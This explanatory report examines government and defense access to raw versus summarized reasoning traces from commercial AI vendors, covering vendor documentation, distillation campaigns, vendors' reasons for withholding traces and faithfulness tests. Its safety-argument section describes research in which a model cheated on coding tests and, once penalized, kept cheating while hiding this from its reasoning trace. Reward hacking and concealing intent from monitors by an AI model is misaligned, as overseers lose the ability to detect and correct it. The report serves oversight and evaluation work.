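# Government access to raw and summarized reasoning in commercial AI models

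## What a reasoning model writes and what the customer receives

Reasoning models are AI language models that generate a long working text before they answer. In it, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and drops whatever fails. The companies that run the best-known commercial models withhold this text from customers, who get either a model-written summary of it or only the answer. Government access to reasoning concerns whether a public buyer, above all a defense department, can obtain the original text, and in what form. The vendor might deliver it to the government's own network. A third party might hold it in escrow, keeping the text or the means to decrypt it and releasing it on agreed conditions. Or the vendor might let cleared reviewers read it, if their security clearances and confidentiality duties cover both classified and proprietary material.

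Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a commercial model whether a gap in a cargo ship's position reports points to sanctions evasion or a faulty transponder. The model answers that evasion is likely and displays four sentences about its reasoning: it looked at the weather, compared the ship's earlier voyages, checked the ownership records and weighed the two explanations. The analyst's superior has to decide whether to act on this answer, and those four sentences are the only evidence of how the model reached it. Nobody at the agency can see the text they came from, which may run to many pages.

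### The trace, the summary and the encrypted copy

The *raw trace* is the complete, unedited text a reasoning model generates before its answer. Vendors and researchers also call it the raw chain of thought. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text that a model writes from the raw trace and that the vendor shows in its place. An *encrypted trace* is a copy of the raw trace that the vendor sends to the customer but that only the vendor can decrypt. The customer's software stores this copy and returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

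The analyst's four sentences are therefore two steps removed from whatever produced the answer. The first step is between the summary and the raw trace. *Summary fidelity* is how accurately and completely a reasoning summary conveys the raw trace. For example, suppose the raw trace for the ship question shows that the model found two databases listing different owners and relied on the one that fit sanctions evasion. A summary that mentions the ownership check but not the disagreement would be accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out the weakest point of the analysis. Anyone with both texts could quickly spot the omission.

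The other step lies between the raw trace and the computation. *Trace faithfulness* is how accurately the raw trace describes what determined the model's answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, calculating each token from its parameters and the text so far. The calculation leaves no written record, so the trace is not a log of it. The trace does influence the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input, but things that never appear in the trace can influence the answer too. Suppose the analyst's question called the ship a "suspected smuggler" and that phrase changed the answer, while the trace discusses only weather and ownership. Both the trace and a perfect summary of it would then mislead readers about why the model gave that answer.

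Giving a government buyer the raw trace closes only the first gap. The government can then check summary fidelity by comparing the summary with the trace, but having the trace does not establish trace faithfulness, which is a property of the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made this reservation when it introduced its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) states that a hidden chain of thought lets the company "read the mind" of the model, provided that the chain is "faithful and legible".

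An incomplete trace can still be useful. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can predict or detect a property of the model's behavior from its trace. If a model nearly always writes down that it is skipping a check, an auditor can catch skipped checks from its traces, even if they leave out other things.

### One request through Anthropic's interface

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells access to them through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests and receive responses. *Thinking*, the company's guide to the models' reasoning feature as it stood on 25 November 2026, includes an example request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The request specifies Claude Opus 5.5 and allows up to 16,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. It sets thinking to "adaptive", which lets the model determine how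 much to reason, and sets the "display" field to "summarized".

Claude generates its raw reasoning trace on the server. A different model then summarizes the trace, quickly enough that the summary can be streamed to the customer while Claude is still working. Claude never receives the summary, so it cannot correct any errors in it.

The response arrives as a thinking block followed by a text block with the answer. The thinking block has two fields. The "thinking" field holds the summary, which in this example is a few lines of Euclid's algorithm showing that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. The "signature" field holds the encrypted trace, a long string of characters. Anthropic writes in its guide that, even in the readable summary, "what you see is never the raw chain of thought", and that no display setting returns the raw text.

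The customer loses little in the greatest common divisor example, since anyone can redo three divisions. The loss is greater for the ship question, because the value of that answer depends on which records the model used and which it set aside, and a reader cannot reconstruct those choices from the conclusion.

A second display setting, "omitted", returns the thinking block with its readable field empty. Anthropic recommends it for applications that do not show reasoning to users, mainly because the answer starts to arrive sooner. It is the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview and every model from the Claude 5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older models default to "summarized". Defense agencies often buy analyst tools that an integrator has built on such an interface. If the integrator left the setting at a default of "omitted", the tool receives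 no summary, and the agency may mistake a configuration setting for a limit of the model.

Anthropic charges for every token of the raw trace at the output rate, whether or not the customer sees a summary, and warns that the billed token count will not match the displayed text. The customer can therefore tell from the bill, at least approximately, how long the raw trace was. If a 20,000-token trace comes with a three-line summary, the customer knows that the summary leaves out a lot, but not what it leaves out.

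Many tools search a database, read the results and search again, and Claude can reason between these steps. On several recent models, it can also write short progress notes telling the user what it has just found and what it will do next. These notes come back in separate thinking blocks. A third display setting, "updates", which Anthropic still labels a test version, shows the notes and hides the reasoning. Under "summarized", the customer gets a summary of both, and according to the guide, nothing distinguishes one kind of block from the other. An auditor reviewing the record of a long database search could therefore mistake a progress note to the user for an extract from the model's reasoning.

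When Anthropic's systems redact part of the reasoning on safety grounds, the response by design omits even a summary of that part. It contains a block with encrypted content and no readable text, whatever the display setting. Defense work is close to the subjects that safety filters are meant to detect, so a defense buyer has more reason than most to ask how often this happens.

Anthropic returns the encrypted trace under both main settings. When the conversation continues, the customer's software sends the block back unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts the trace in its signature field so that the model can use its original reasoning again. The software must return the block during a series of tool calls. Anthropic tells customers not to interpret the signature field. The field also lets the server verify that Claude produced the block, which presumably explains its name, though an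 ordinary cryptographic signature authenticates a message without containing it.

This copy is of limited use to the customer. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read the encrypted blocks that either one produces. Blocks from four recent models work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. For seven recent models, the server also checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed, and can reject the request if it has. If a government archived these signatures, only one company could decrypt the text in them, and under present rules that company's servers accept it only in the setting it came from. The question behind escrow is whether a third party could hold the means to decrypt it.

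An analyst could ask the model to write out its full reasoning in the answer, but the guide of 25 November lists six Claude models that might refuse, with the refusal categorized as "reasoning_extraction". By 30 November Anthropic had reworded the passage. The new text in Anthropic's *Thinking* attributes the refusals to "some models" and moves the list to another page. It also corrects the description of what customers see in the thinking blocks from the model's reasoning to "a summary of the model's reasoning". A model that complied with the analyst's request would be composing a new text, with no assurance that it matched the raw trace.

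### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The other large American vendors have much the same arrangement. OpenAI's developer guide, as of 22 November 2026, states that the company does not expose its models' raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking* (24 June 2026 version), every step of reasoning comes with an encrypted signature and, optionally, a summary. xAI's *Reasoning*, last updated on 23 November 2026, covers Grok 4.7 and describes summaries and an encrypted copy.

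| Vendor and date of guide | Raw text | Summary | Encrypted copy | Any negotiated access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 25 November 2026 | No, at any display setting | Yes, but off by default on recent models | Yes, in the signature field of each thinking block | None described; in October 2025, through the sales team for Claude 4 |
| OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | No | On request; some customers must first verify their organization | Yes, by default when OpenAI does not store the response | None described |
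| Google, 24 June 2026 | No, only the summary leaves the API | On request | Yes, in every thought step | None described |
| xAI, 23 November 2026 | None described | Yes, for Grok 4.7 | Yes, on every reply through its Responses API | None described |

All four vendors charge for the tokens of the raw trace. OpenAI says a trace usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A sample usage record in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024, or about 86 percent, are reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. Google's sample record has 297 thought tokens and 171 output tokens.

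The column for encrypted copies is nearly uniform, but the vendors describe what they send differently. Anthropic calls its signature an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. OpenAI refers to encrypted reasoning tokens, which means the same thing. Google describes "an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state", and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* uses nearly the same wording. That representation might be the complete text, or it might be something more compact that the model can use but a person could not read even after decryption. According to Google's guide, some reasoning content, such as images, may have no text summary. A buyer who planned to rely on Google's signatures as a sealed record of the raw trace would need Google to confirm that they contain the text.

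OpenAI restricts its encrypted copy much as Anthropic does. The API drops earlier reasoning when the customer moves to another model family, a less capable model or another organization. From version 6.2 of the GPT models onward, it also drops the reasoning when someone has edited the preceding conversation or the end user's identifier has changed. OpenAI describes these removals as one of its safeguards against *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. When the customer lets OpenAI store responses, the software can refer to an earlier response by its number, and the reasoning carries over without the customer handling the encrypted text.

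xAI is the least explicit of the four. Its guide contains no flat statement that the raw text is unavailable, only a statement that for Grok 4.7 the company exposes summaries. It does mention that sending the encrypted copy by default does not stop the company from keeping the thinking trace on its own servers, so that the model can use it again later. A buyer should take note of that last point, since a trace the vendor has kept is one a contract could at least ask for.

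The vendors' printed samples may be an unreliable guide to what their summaries look like. xAI's sample for Grok 4.7 works out the speed of a projectile launched from a cliff, in the first person and with every equation, and reads much like a raw trace. But the same sample, identical except for a missing space, appeared in the June 2026 version of xAI's *Reasoning* as an example for Grok 4.3, so it can't be evidence of how the current model's summaries look. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question that asked only for the capital of France, is also in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question") and is mostly about how brief and direct the answer should be. The first person makes it easy to forget that the reader is seeing a summarizer's output rather than the raw trace.

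Defense customers often reach a model through a cloud provider, which may pass on less than the developer offers. According to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, Grok reasoning models on that platform return a count of the reasoning tokens but no field for reasoning content. The page's example is Grok 4.1 Fast, an older model than the one in xAI's own guide, so the two pages are not strictly comparable. But they do show that a buyer can't determine what a particular contract supplies from the developer's documentation alone.

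The names companies give to reasoning output can also cause problems if a contract repeats them. Anthropic's "thinking" field holds a summary. xAI's guide lists "Reasoning Trace" among the key features of its models, but the section under that heading covers only a token count and, for some models, an encrypted copy of the reasoning. A clause that requires "thinking output" or "the reasoning trace" could therefore give the government only what every other customer already gets. The clause has to require the complete reasoning text as generated, in readable form.

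### From o1 to the current documentation

OpenAI hid the reasoning trace of o1, the first of these commercial products, from the start. When it released a preview of the model on 12 September 2024, it announced that users would see a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and hoped to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. The same announcement showed o1-preview's chain of thought on several hard problems, so the company was willing to publish traces it had selected.

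OpenAI also treats the models it gives away differently from the ones it hosts. Its gpt-oss is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, so whoever runs it sees everything it generates. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass the raw text along, and says that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

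Other vendors began with more open displays and then withdrew them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, returned its full thinking output. Grok 3 Mini, a small xAI model from April 2025, apparently did too. Box, a company that offers outside models to its own customers, describes the model's raw thinking traces as accessible in its *xai grok 3 mini beta model card*, though this is weaker evidence than a page from xAI would be. Google also once returned raw thoughts through its API. *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, is a complaint that they had disappeared from AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers. A participant who writes as a member of the Gemini team explains in the thread that Google had removed them from the API first and left them in AI Studio for a while. The same participant promised better summaries, and could imagine that in the long term "raw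 thoughts becomes a critical requirement of all AI systems", because models do more and more of their work in the reasoning steps and developers need to follow it. The reply doesn't commit Google to anything, but people on the vendor's side rarely acknowledge this need.

Anthropic withdrew raw reasoning from customers in stages. It introduced summaries with the Claude 4 models in May 2025 and at first presented them as an exception. It announced that about 5 percent of thought processes were long enough to need condensing and that the rest would appear in full, and it said much the same when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. However, the 27 October 2025 version of its technical documentation described the output of Claude 4 models as a summary of the full thinking process, with more detail in the first few lines, and added that the way Anthropic summarized might change. Later,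 with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the detailed opening lines and summarized from the first token. With Claude Opus 4.7, customers had to switch on the summary to see it. In the guide of November 2026, which still covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic states that customers never see the raw text and makes no exception for that model. Either Anthropic changed how it treated older models at some point, or one of the two descriptions is imprecise.

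Encrypted reasoning, by contrast, became easier to get during 2026. In June, OpenAI customers who did not want responses stored had to ask for it with each request, and xAI customers also had to ask for it. By November both companies were sending it by default, xAI with every reply from Grok 4.7 and OpenAI whenever it did not store the response. Customers now hold more of their models' reasoning than they did a year or two ago, but they cannot read the encrypted copies.

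For a time, Anthropic's documentation told customers how to ask for raw reasoning instead of summaries. The October 2025 version directed them to the sales team in "rare cases where you need access to full thinking output for Claude 4 models". This is the clearest public sign that a leading vendor would consider supplying the raw trace by agreement. The documentation did not specify a price, which customers would qualify or how the output would be delivered, and it does not establish that anyone ever received it.

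The invitation had been removed from the guide by 25 November 2026. The passage on summarized thinking, where it used to appear, now says that no display setting returns the raw text. The removal therefore happened within a thirteen-month window, which one later document may narrow. *Extended thinking* (2026), which Amazon Web Services (AWS) published on 5 January 2026 for its European Sovereign Cloud, still told customers who wanted the full thinking output of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. If AWS was keeping up with Anthropic's changes, the route was open at the start of 2026 and was closed, or at least no longer publicly mentioned, within the following eleven months. But the AWS page was a draft for a private preview, and resellers' documentation often lags behind the original, so the thirteen-month estimate is safer.

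Private terms may still exist even though the sentence has disappeared. Public documentation describes the standard product, and "no display setting" covers only what a customer can configure, not what Anthropic might agree to in a negotiated contract. The company may have ended the arrangement. It may equally have kept it for the few customers who qualify and removed the sentence because it was tired of inquiries from those who never would. The guides from OpenAI, Google and xAI describe no such route, but these companies may also have private terms, since a developer guide is an unlikely place to find the terms of a defense agreement. A government negotiator can cite the October 2025 sentence as evidence that Anthropic once considered full output negotiable, but only the company or a contract can show whether it still does.

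## Vendors' reasons for withholding raw traces

Vendors will probably give a government negotiator who asks for raw traces the same reasons they have already given in public. OpenAI gave most of them in its o1 announcement, which cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to keep the trace fit for monitoring. Anthropic's guide adds that summaries prevent misuse. The companies wrote these explanations for a mass market, where almost anyone with a payment card can become a customer. Several of their premises fit poorly when the customer is a defense department with cleared staff and a network that has no connection to the internet.

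### The competitive argument

OpenAI's announcement mentions competitive advantage without explaining it. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, a software developer's reaction on the day of the release, took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning work it had invested in. What vendors have published since supports his reading. Spelled out, the argument is:

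1. A raw trace shows how a strong model works through a problem, which makes it better training material than the answer alone.
2. Rivals will collect such material on a large scale if they can.
3. A summary is much less useful to them than the raw trace.
4. Therefore, a vendor that wants to keep its lead should show customers a summary at most.

The first premise follows from how distillation works. A student model learns by predicting the teacher's text one token at a time. If the teacher's text for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is just "21", the student has very little to learn from. If the text includes the three divisions that lead to 21, the student gets practice at each of them. The raw trace of a harder problem would also show how the teacher found and corrected a mistake. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*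 likewise explains that reasoning text teaches a student model a method and not just facts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for hostile distillation.

A small number of reasoning traces can be enough to improve another model. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), sharply improved an open model's results in competition mathematics by training it on only 1,000 problems with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Google still returned raw thoughts at the time.

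Evidence for the second premise accumulated during 2026. In a February memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes a passage about code that DeepSeek employees had written to collect outputs for distillation automatically. Neither quotation gives the volume of outputs collected.

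Google and Anthropic have published figures on attempts to copy their models' abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning. Google believes the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English, and reports that its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published later the same month, accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September Anthropic was naming seven laboratories, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges in three months to one of them, Alibaba. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas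 de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September figures for three of the others.

| Source | Who collected | Period | Volume | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive topics |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Multi-step work with tools, coding, vision; later also reasoning traces |
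| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Gemini's reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| Infobae, on Anthropic's September report | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, among other things |
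| Infobae, on Anthropic's September report | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Claude's replies to requests from DeepSeek's own users |
| Infobae, on Anthropic's September report | Zhipu (Z.ai) | June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Partly reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 (770,609 exchanges in ten days) |

These totals include many exchanges aimed at capabilities other than reasoning. About four-fifths of the exchanges in the February report came from MiniMax, which Anthropic says targeted coding and tool use. DeepSeek, whose list of targets starts with reasoning, made about 1 percent. The Alibaba case is much closer to what the vendors fear, since Anthropic says the whole campaign targeted Claude's reasoning and believes the results went into three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Even in that case, Alibaba may have received newly composed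 text rather than the hidden trace.

DeepSeek had about eighty times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, but better detection may explain some of the increase.

The figures come from the vendors, who have an interest in them. Anthropic, for example, uses its February findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But the US government has reached much the same view. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, issued a joint warning with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, names six companies that, in the agencies' judgment, extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with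 the Chinese government's awareness. It lists extracting reasoning among the advanced tactics and describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

The warning is careless in places, so its details need some caution. It describes DeepSeek gathering material for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The agencies and all three vendors agree that rivals try to obtain models' reasoning on a large scale, and I know of no serious argument to the contrary.

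The agencies recommend that vendors detect suspicious use, share intelligence and "subtly alter responses" for accounts they suspect of distillation. An analyst would have no way of noticing a subtly altered answer, so a government buyer should ask the vendor to confirm that no such countermeasure applies to the government's accounts.

The third premise, that a summary is much less useful to a rival than the raw trace, has the least support. Ordinary outputs are good training material. The agencies' list of DeepSeek's sources includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which answer without writing a hidden trace first. Most of the campaigns in the table took place after the vendors had stopped showing raw text, so the laboratories evidently still found them worthwhile. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) and other research from the same year report partial recovery of hidden traces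 from commercial models, although outsiders cannot compare the results with the originals.

Summaries still have some value as a defense against distillation. Anthropic describes one laboratory that tried over twelve thousand different requests for Claude's reasoning, the vast majority of which failed, and that much effort takes a rival time and money. Training the same student model on answers, on summaries and on raw traces, then comparing the gains, would settle how much protection summaries give. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it does not separate the three kinds of text. Until someone publishes the comparison, it is fair to say that summaries slow rivals down by an unknown amount.

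A rival laboratory could learn as much from a raw trace held on a government server as from one held anywhere else. But a defense department is not itself a rival laboratory, so a vendor that refuses it access on competitive grounds has to argue that the traces would reach a rival through the department.

### The argument from misuse

In its guide, Anthropic justifies its summaries by writing that they keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". It does not define misuse there, and the word could cover two different things.

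One reason is the risk of distillation. In its September report, Anthropic lists distillation as a form of misuse alongside cyberattacks and weapons development, and argues that it endangers more than the company's revenue. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. According to Anthropic, a distilled model can also help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability transfers between fields. On this reading, the argument has the same premises as the competitive one but adds a public danger to the commercial loss.

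Vendors may also withhold a trace because it contains something harmful. A model might work through part of the chemistry of a nerve agent before refusing, which would make the trace unsafe to show even though the answer is safe. This is a good reason to hide the trace from the public, but a much weaker reason to hide it from a cleared evaluator whose job is to find out how the model handles such requests, and who may already work with more dangerous material. The trace would still need protection, but defense departments have long experience protecting dangerous technical information.

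### The safety argument

OpenAI's safety argument is less obvious, because it presents hiding the trace as a way to keep it honest. The announcement can be reduced to four steps:

1. The company may want to monitor the trace, for example for signs that the model is manipulating the user.
2. Monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so the company "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace.
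3. A trace without such training may contain text that is unfit for users.
4. Therefore, users should not see the trace.

In OpenAI's wording, only the third step links the second step, which is about training, to the conclusion, which is about display. That third step is about what users should see. A stronger version of the argument adds a premise that the announcement does not state, that the company will come under pressure to train the trace if people can see it.

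The model in the ship example might write in its trace that crews from a certain country usually lie, and then give a neutral answer. If a customer posts a screenshot and journalists call the company, the quickest remedy is to reward traces that contain no such remarks. The new traces will look better, and nobody at the company has to intend any deception. But the model may still treat those crews as liars when it weighs the evidence, and a monitor reading the trace would no longer see that. User ratings can have a similar effect without any scandal. If users see the trace next to the answer and the company trains on their ratings, it is partly training the model to write traces that people like.

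In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the central worry. Their model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its trace that it would cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the trace. The researchers then penalized these passages during training. A little of this training improved the model's behavior, but with more of it, the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

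This is good evidence for the second step of OpenAI's argument, at least for the kind of task the researchers studied. It is not evidence that showing a trace leads a company to train it, since the researchers applied the penalty deliberately and no audience was involved. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss suggests that the link is not inevitable, because the company knew that anyone who ran the model could read its raw trace.

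The strength of the safety argument in a defense setting depends on how reviewers use the traces. Cleared reviewers with confidentiality duties will not post screenshots, which removes the most obvious source of pressure on vendors, but they could create another. If a program office marked a vendor down each time a trace contained something alarming, the vendor would have a strong financial reason to train the model to leave such passages out, and the office would end up with reassuring traces from a model that behaved no better. Evaluators can avoid this by grading the model's behavior and using the trace to explain it. They also need to keep their comments on particular traces out of the vendor's training data. The safety argument therefore supports careful government use of traces but does not justify withholding them entirely.

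OpenAI wanted a hidden trace that it could monitor itself, but on a classified network a vendor's ordinary staff cannot read the traces. If the government cannot read them either, there may be no monitoring unless the vendor installs an automated monitor inside the network. The government would then depend on that monitor without being able to check its inputs.

### Operators and evaluators

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by user experience, but one reasonable argument is that most people who ask a question want the answer, and raw traces are long and full of false starts that will slow them down or mislead them. A summary therefore serves them better. Willison objected to the decision because he builds software on these models and wants to know how they evaluated a complex prompt. He and OpenAI seem to have had different readers in mind, and defense organizations have both kinds.

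An *operator* uses the model's answer to do a job, often with little time. An *evaluator* checks whether the model is fit for that job, before the purchase, periodically afterward, or when something has gone wrong. Suppose the trace for the ship question is twelve pages long. On page three, the model writes that the crew probably switched off the transponder to meet another tanker at sea. On page seven, it finds that a receiving station was down that night and rejects that explanation. An operator who skims the trace and stops at page three may take away the rejected explanation. The evaluator needs both pages to judge whether the model had good grounds for rejecting it and whether it should have checked the receiving station first.

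Raw text could also mislead an operator by looking diligent. A tired reader may trust an answer more because it comes with twelve pages of careful-sounding, first-person work, although the length is no evidence that the answer is right. OpenAI's argument therefore applies to defense operators, perhaps more strongly than to ordinary users, because their mistakes can have worse consequences. It does not apply to evaluators, who have time to read the text and need the parts that a summary leaves out.

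Whether someone is an operator or an evaluator depends on the task they are doing. The analyst's superior is an operator when she decides whether to have the ship boarded, and she is better off without the trace then. If the boarding goes badly and she has to help establish why, she becomes an evaluator and needs the trace, so someone must have kept it.

The speed advantage that Anthropic claims for omitting summaries is no obstacle here, since an evaluator can read a stored copy the next day.

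### The vendor's reply about leaks

A vendor can accept much of this and still refuse to share raw traces. Its staff may trust the evaluators, but the government's copy could leak or reach a contractor that competes with the vendor. This risk explains how sharing traces with the government could help a competitor, which the competitive argument had left unexplained. A department would have difficulty dismissing the concern as a pretext when its own agency has warned the industry about reasoning extraction.

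The distillers' methods give the reply some support. According to Anthropic, they often use stolen credentials that belong to legitimate companies. If certain government accounts could obtain raw traces, distillers would have reason to steal those accounts' credentials. A closed network blocks that route, because a password is of little use to someone who cannot reach the login page. Anthropic also had not seen any distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. This is weak evidence, since an attempt could have gone unnoticed, but it is consistent with the idea that a small, vetted group of customers exposes a vendor less than an open market does.

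People with authorized access to a closed network could still leak raw traces from it. Defense departments hire contractors to integrate software and run tests, and some of these firms build AI models or work closely with others that do. A security clearance means that the government trusts a person with its secrets, which gives the vendor no assurance about that person's commercial loyalties. A vendor can reasonably ask who the reviewers work for and who they will be free to work for next. What it could recover after a leak would depend on trade-secret law and the contract.

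The risk also depends on how many traces the government holds. An organization that ran 10,000 queries a day and kept every trace would have about 3.65 million after a year, more than the number of exchanges in Moonshot's campaign as Anthropic described it in February. A sample of 500 traces for an evaluation poses less risk. A vendor can cite Muennighoff's 1,000 problems to show that even small collections have value, but those researchers chose their problems for quality, difficulty and variety, across about 50 subjects. Five hundred traces about ship movements would be a poor substitute, and would probably be of little use to a laboratory that can already train strong reasoning models.

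The government would have to protect an archive of raw traces strictly even if the vendor did not ask, because the trace of a classified question will usually contain classified material. A foreign intelligence service would want that material whether or not anyone could train a model on it. This protection should reassure the vendor about outsiders, but much less about contractors with a legitimate reason to use the archive.

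Vendors' concern that traces could be stolen from the government applies only when access gives the government copies. If reviewers read the traces on a machine the vendor controls and leave with only their findings, the government has no archive to steal. Reviewers' memories would still be a concern for the vendor, but no one can train a model at scale on what reviewers remember.

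## What can be tested with a summary and what needs the raw trace

A department that asks a vendor for raw traces should be able to name the tests it cannot run without them. Some tests that researchers use need only the model's answers. Others require the tester to alter the trace and let the model continue from the altered version, which would not be possible under a contract that only delivered traces, even in full.

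### Five levels of access

1. Answers only. If the buyer's own software runs the searches that the model requests, the buyer also has a log of them.
2. Answers and summaries. The standard products of the large American vendors stop here. The encrypted trace does not raise the level, since the buyer cannot read it.
3. Readable raw traces.
4. Raw traces that the tester can edit, cut short or resample. The model must accept the altered text as its own reasoning and carry on from it.
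5. Model weights and internal activations. The weights are the model's parameters, and the activations are the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as gpt-oss has both.

Each level includes everything in the levels before it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with four tiers: internal computation, raw trace, processed trace and user-facing explanation. That scale ranks what a reader can see, while the list above also separates reading a trace from altering it, because a contract could easily grant one without the other.

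Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a vendor's summarizer can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can add coherence or claims that the trace does not support. In the ship example, a summary might give only the final view and omit the tanker explanation that the model first adopted and later rejected.

### The tests and what they require

| Test | Lowest level | What a tester with less access can still do |
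|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and consistency of answers | 1, answers only | |
| Planted hint: did it change the answer? | 1, answers only | |
| Planted hint: did the trace disclose it? | 3, readable traces | Count the summaries that mention it |
| Comparison of summary with trace | 3, readable traces | Check some statements in the summary against search logs |
| Truncation | 4, editable traces | Switch reasoning off, on models that allow it |
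| Inserted error | 4, editable traces | Put the error in the question instead, which is a different test |
| Resampling from the middle of a trace | 4, editable traces | Repeat the whole request |
| Reading or altering activations | 5, weights and activations | |

In a *planted-hint test*, the tester adds something to the question that ought not to affect the answer, and then checks whether the trace admits that it did. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

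1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favors one particular wrong option. One of the six kinds of hint is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes in that option.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer has changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. In the influential cases, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

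The disclosure rate is the share of influential cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. Only the last step needs the trace, so any customer can do the first three with answers alone and measure how easily a phrase like "suspected smuggler" sways a model. For an analyst's tool, that measurement may matter more than the disclosure rate.

Commercial models complicate the third step. Young ran the models at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and Anthropic says its recent models reject any request that changes it. A tester therefore has to repeat each question and compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the model answers "evasion" in 60 of 100 runs without the phrase and in 90 of 100 runs with it. The phrase has added about 30 such answers, but nobody can tell which 30 of the 90 they are, and the tester should not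 expect all 90 traces to mention the phrase.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, accounts for this kind of randomness in its test design. The researchers also give the monitor, the model that reads the output and looks for signs of the hint's influence, the same prompt for every run, saying that the hint was present even when it was not. If the monitor reports influence merely because the prompt mentions a hint, it will do so in the control runs too, and the researchers can correct for it.

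The measured disclosure rate also depends on the judge. Young assessed the same 10,276 influential cases with two automated methods and got rates of 69.7 percent and 82.6 percent. A buyer comparing two models, or two versions of one model, should use the same judge for both.

*Truncation* tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. The tester cuts off a finished trace after, say, a quarter of its length, makes the model answer immediately, and compares the result with the original answer. Repeating this at several cut points shows where the answer settles. If the ship answer is already "evasion" after page one and never changes, the remaining eleven pages had little effect on it. In experiments on Claude models that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues truncated reasoning this way, and also added mistakes to it and paraphrased it.

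In an *inserted-error test*, the tester replaces a step in the trace with a wrong one, such as a claim that the receiving station was working normally that night, and lets the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that part of its reasoning. If it doesn't, the model either noticed the error or was never relying on the step. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) inserted a flawed step halfway through the traces of Qwen 3-4B, a small open-weight model that had to judge whether requests to a music assistant were safe. It also used level 5 access to track, from step to step, an activation pattern associated with unsafe requests. When errors in the trace hurt the model's performance, the inserted step caused a lasting shift in that pattern. In easy cases, the shift was small and soon faded.

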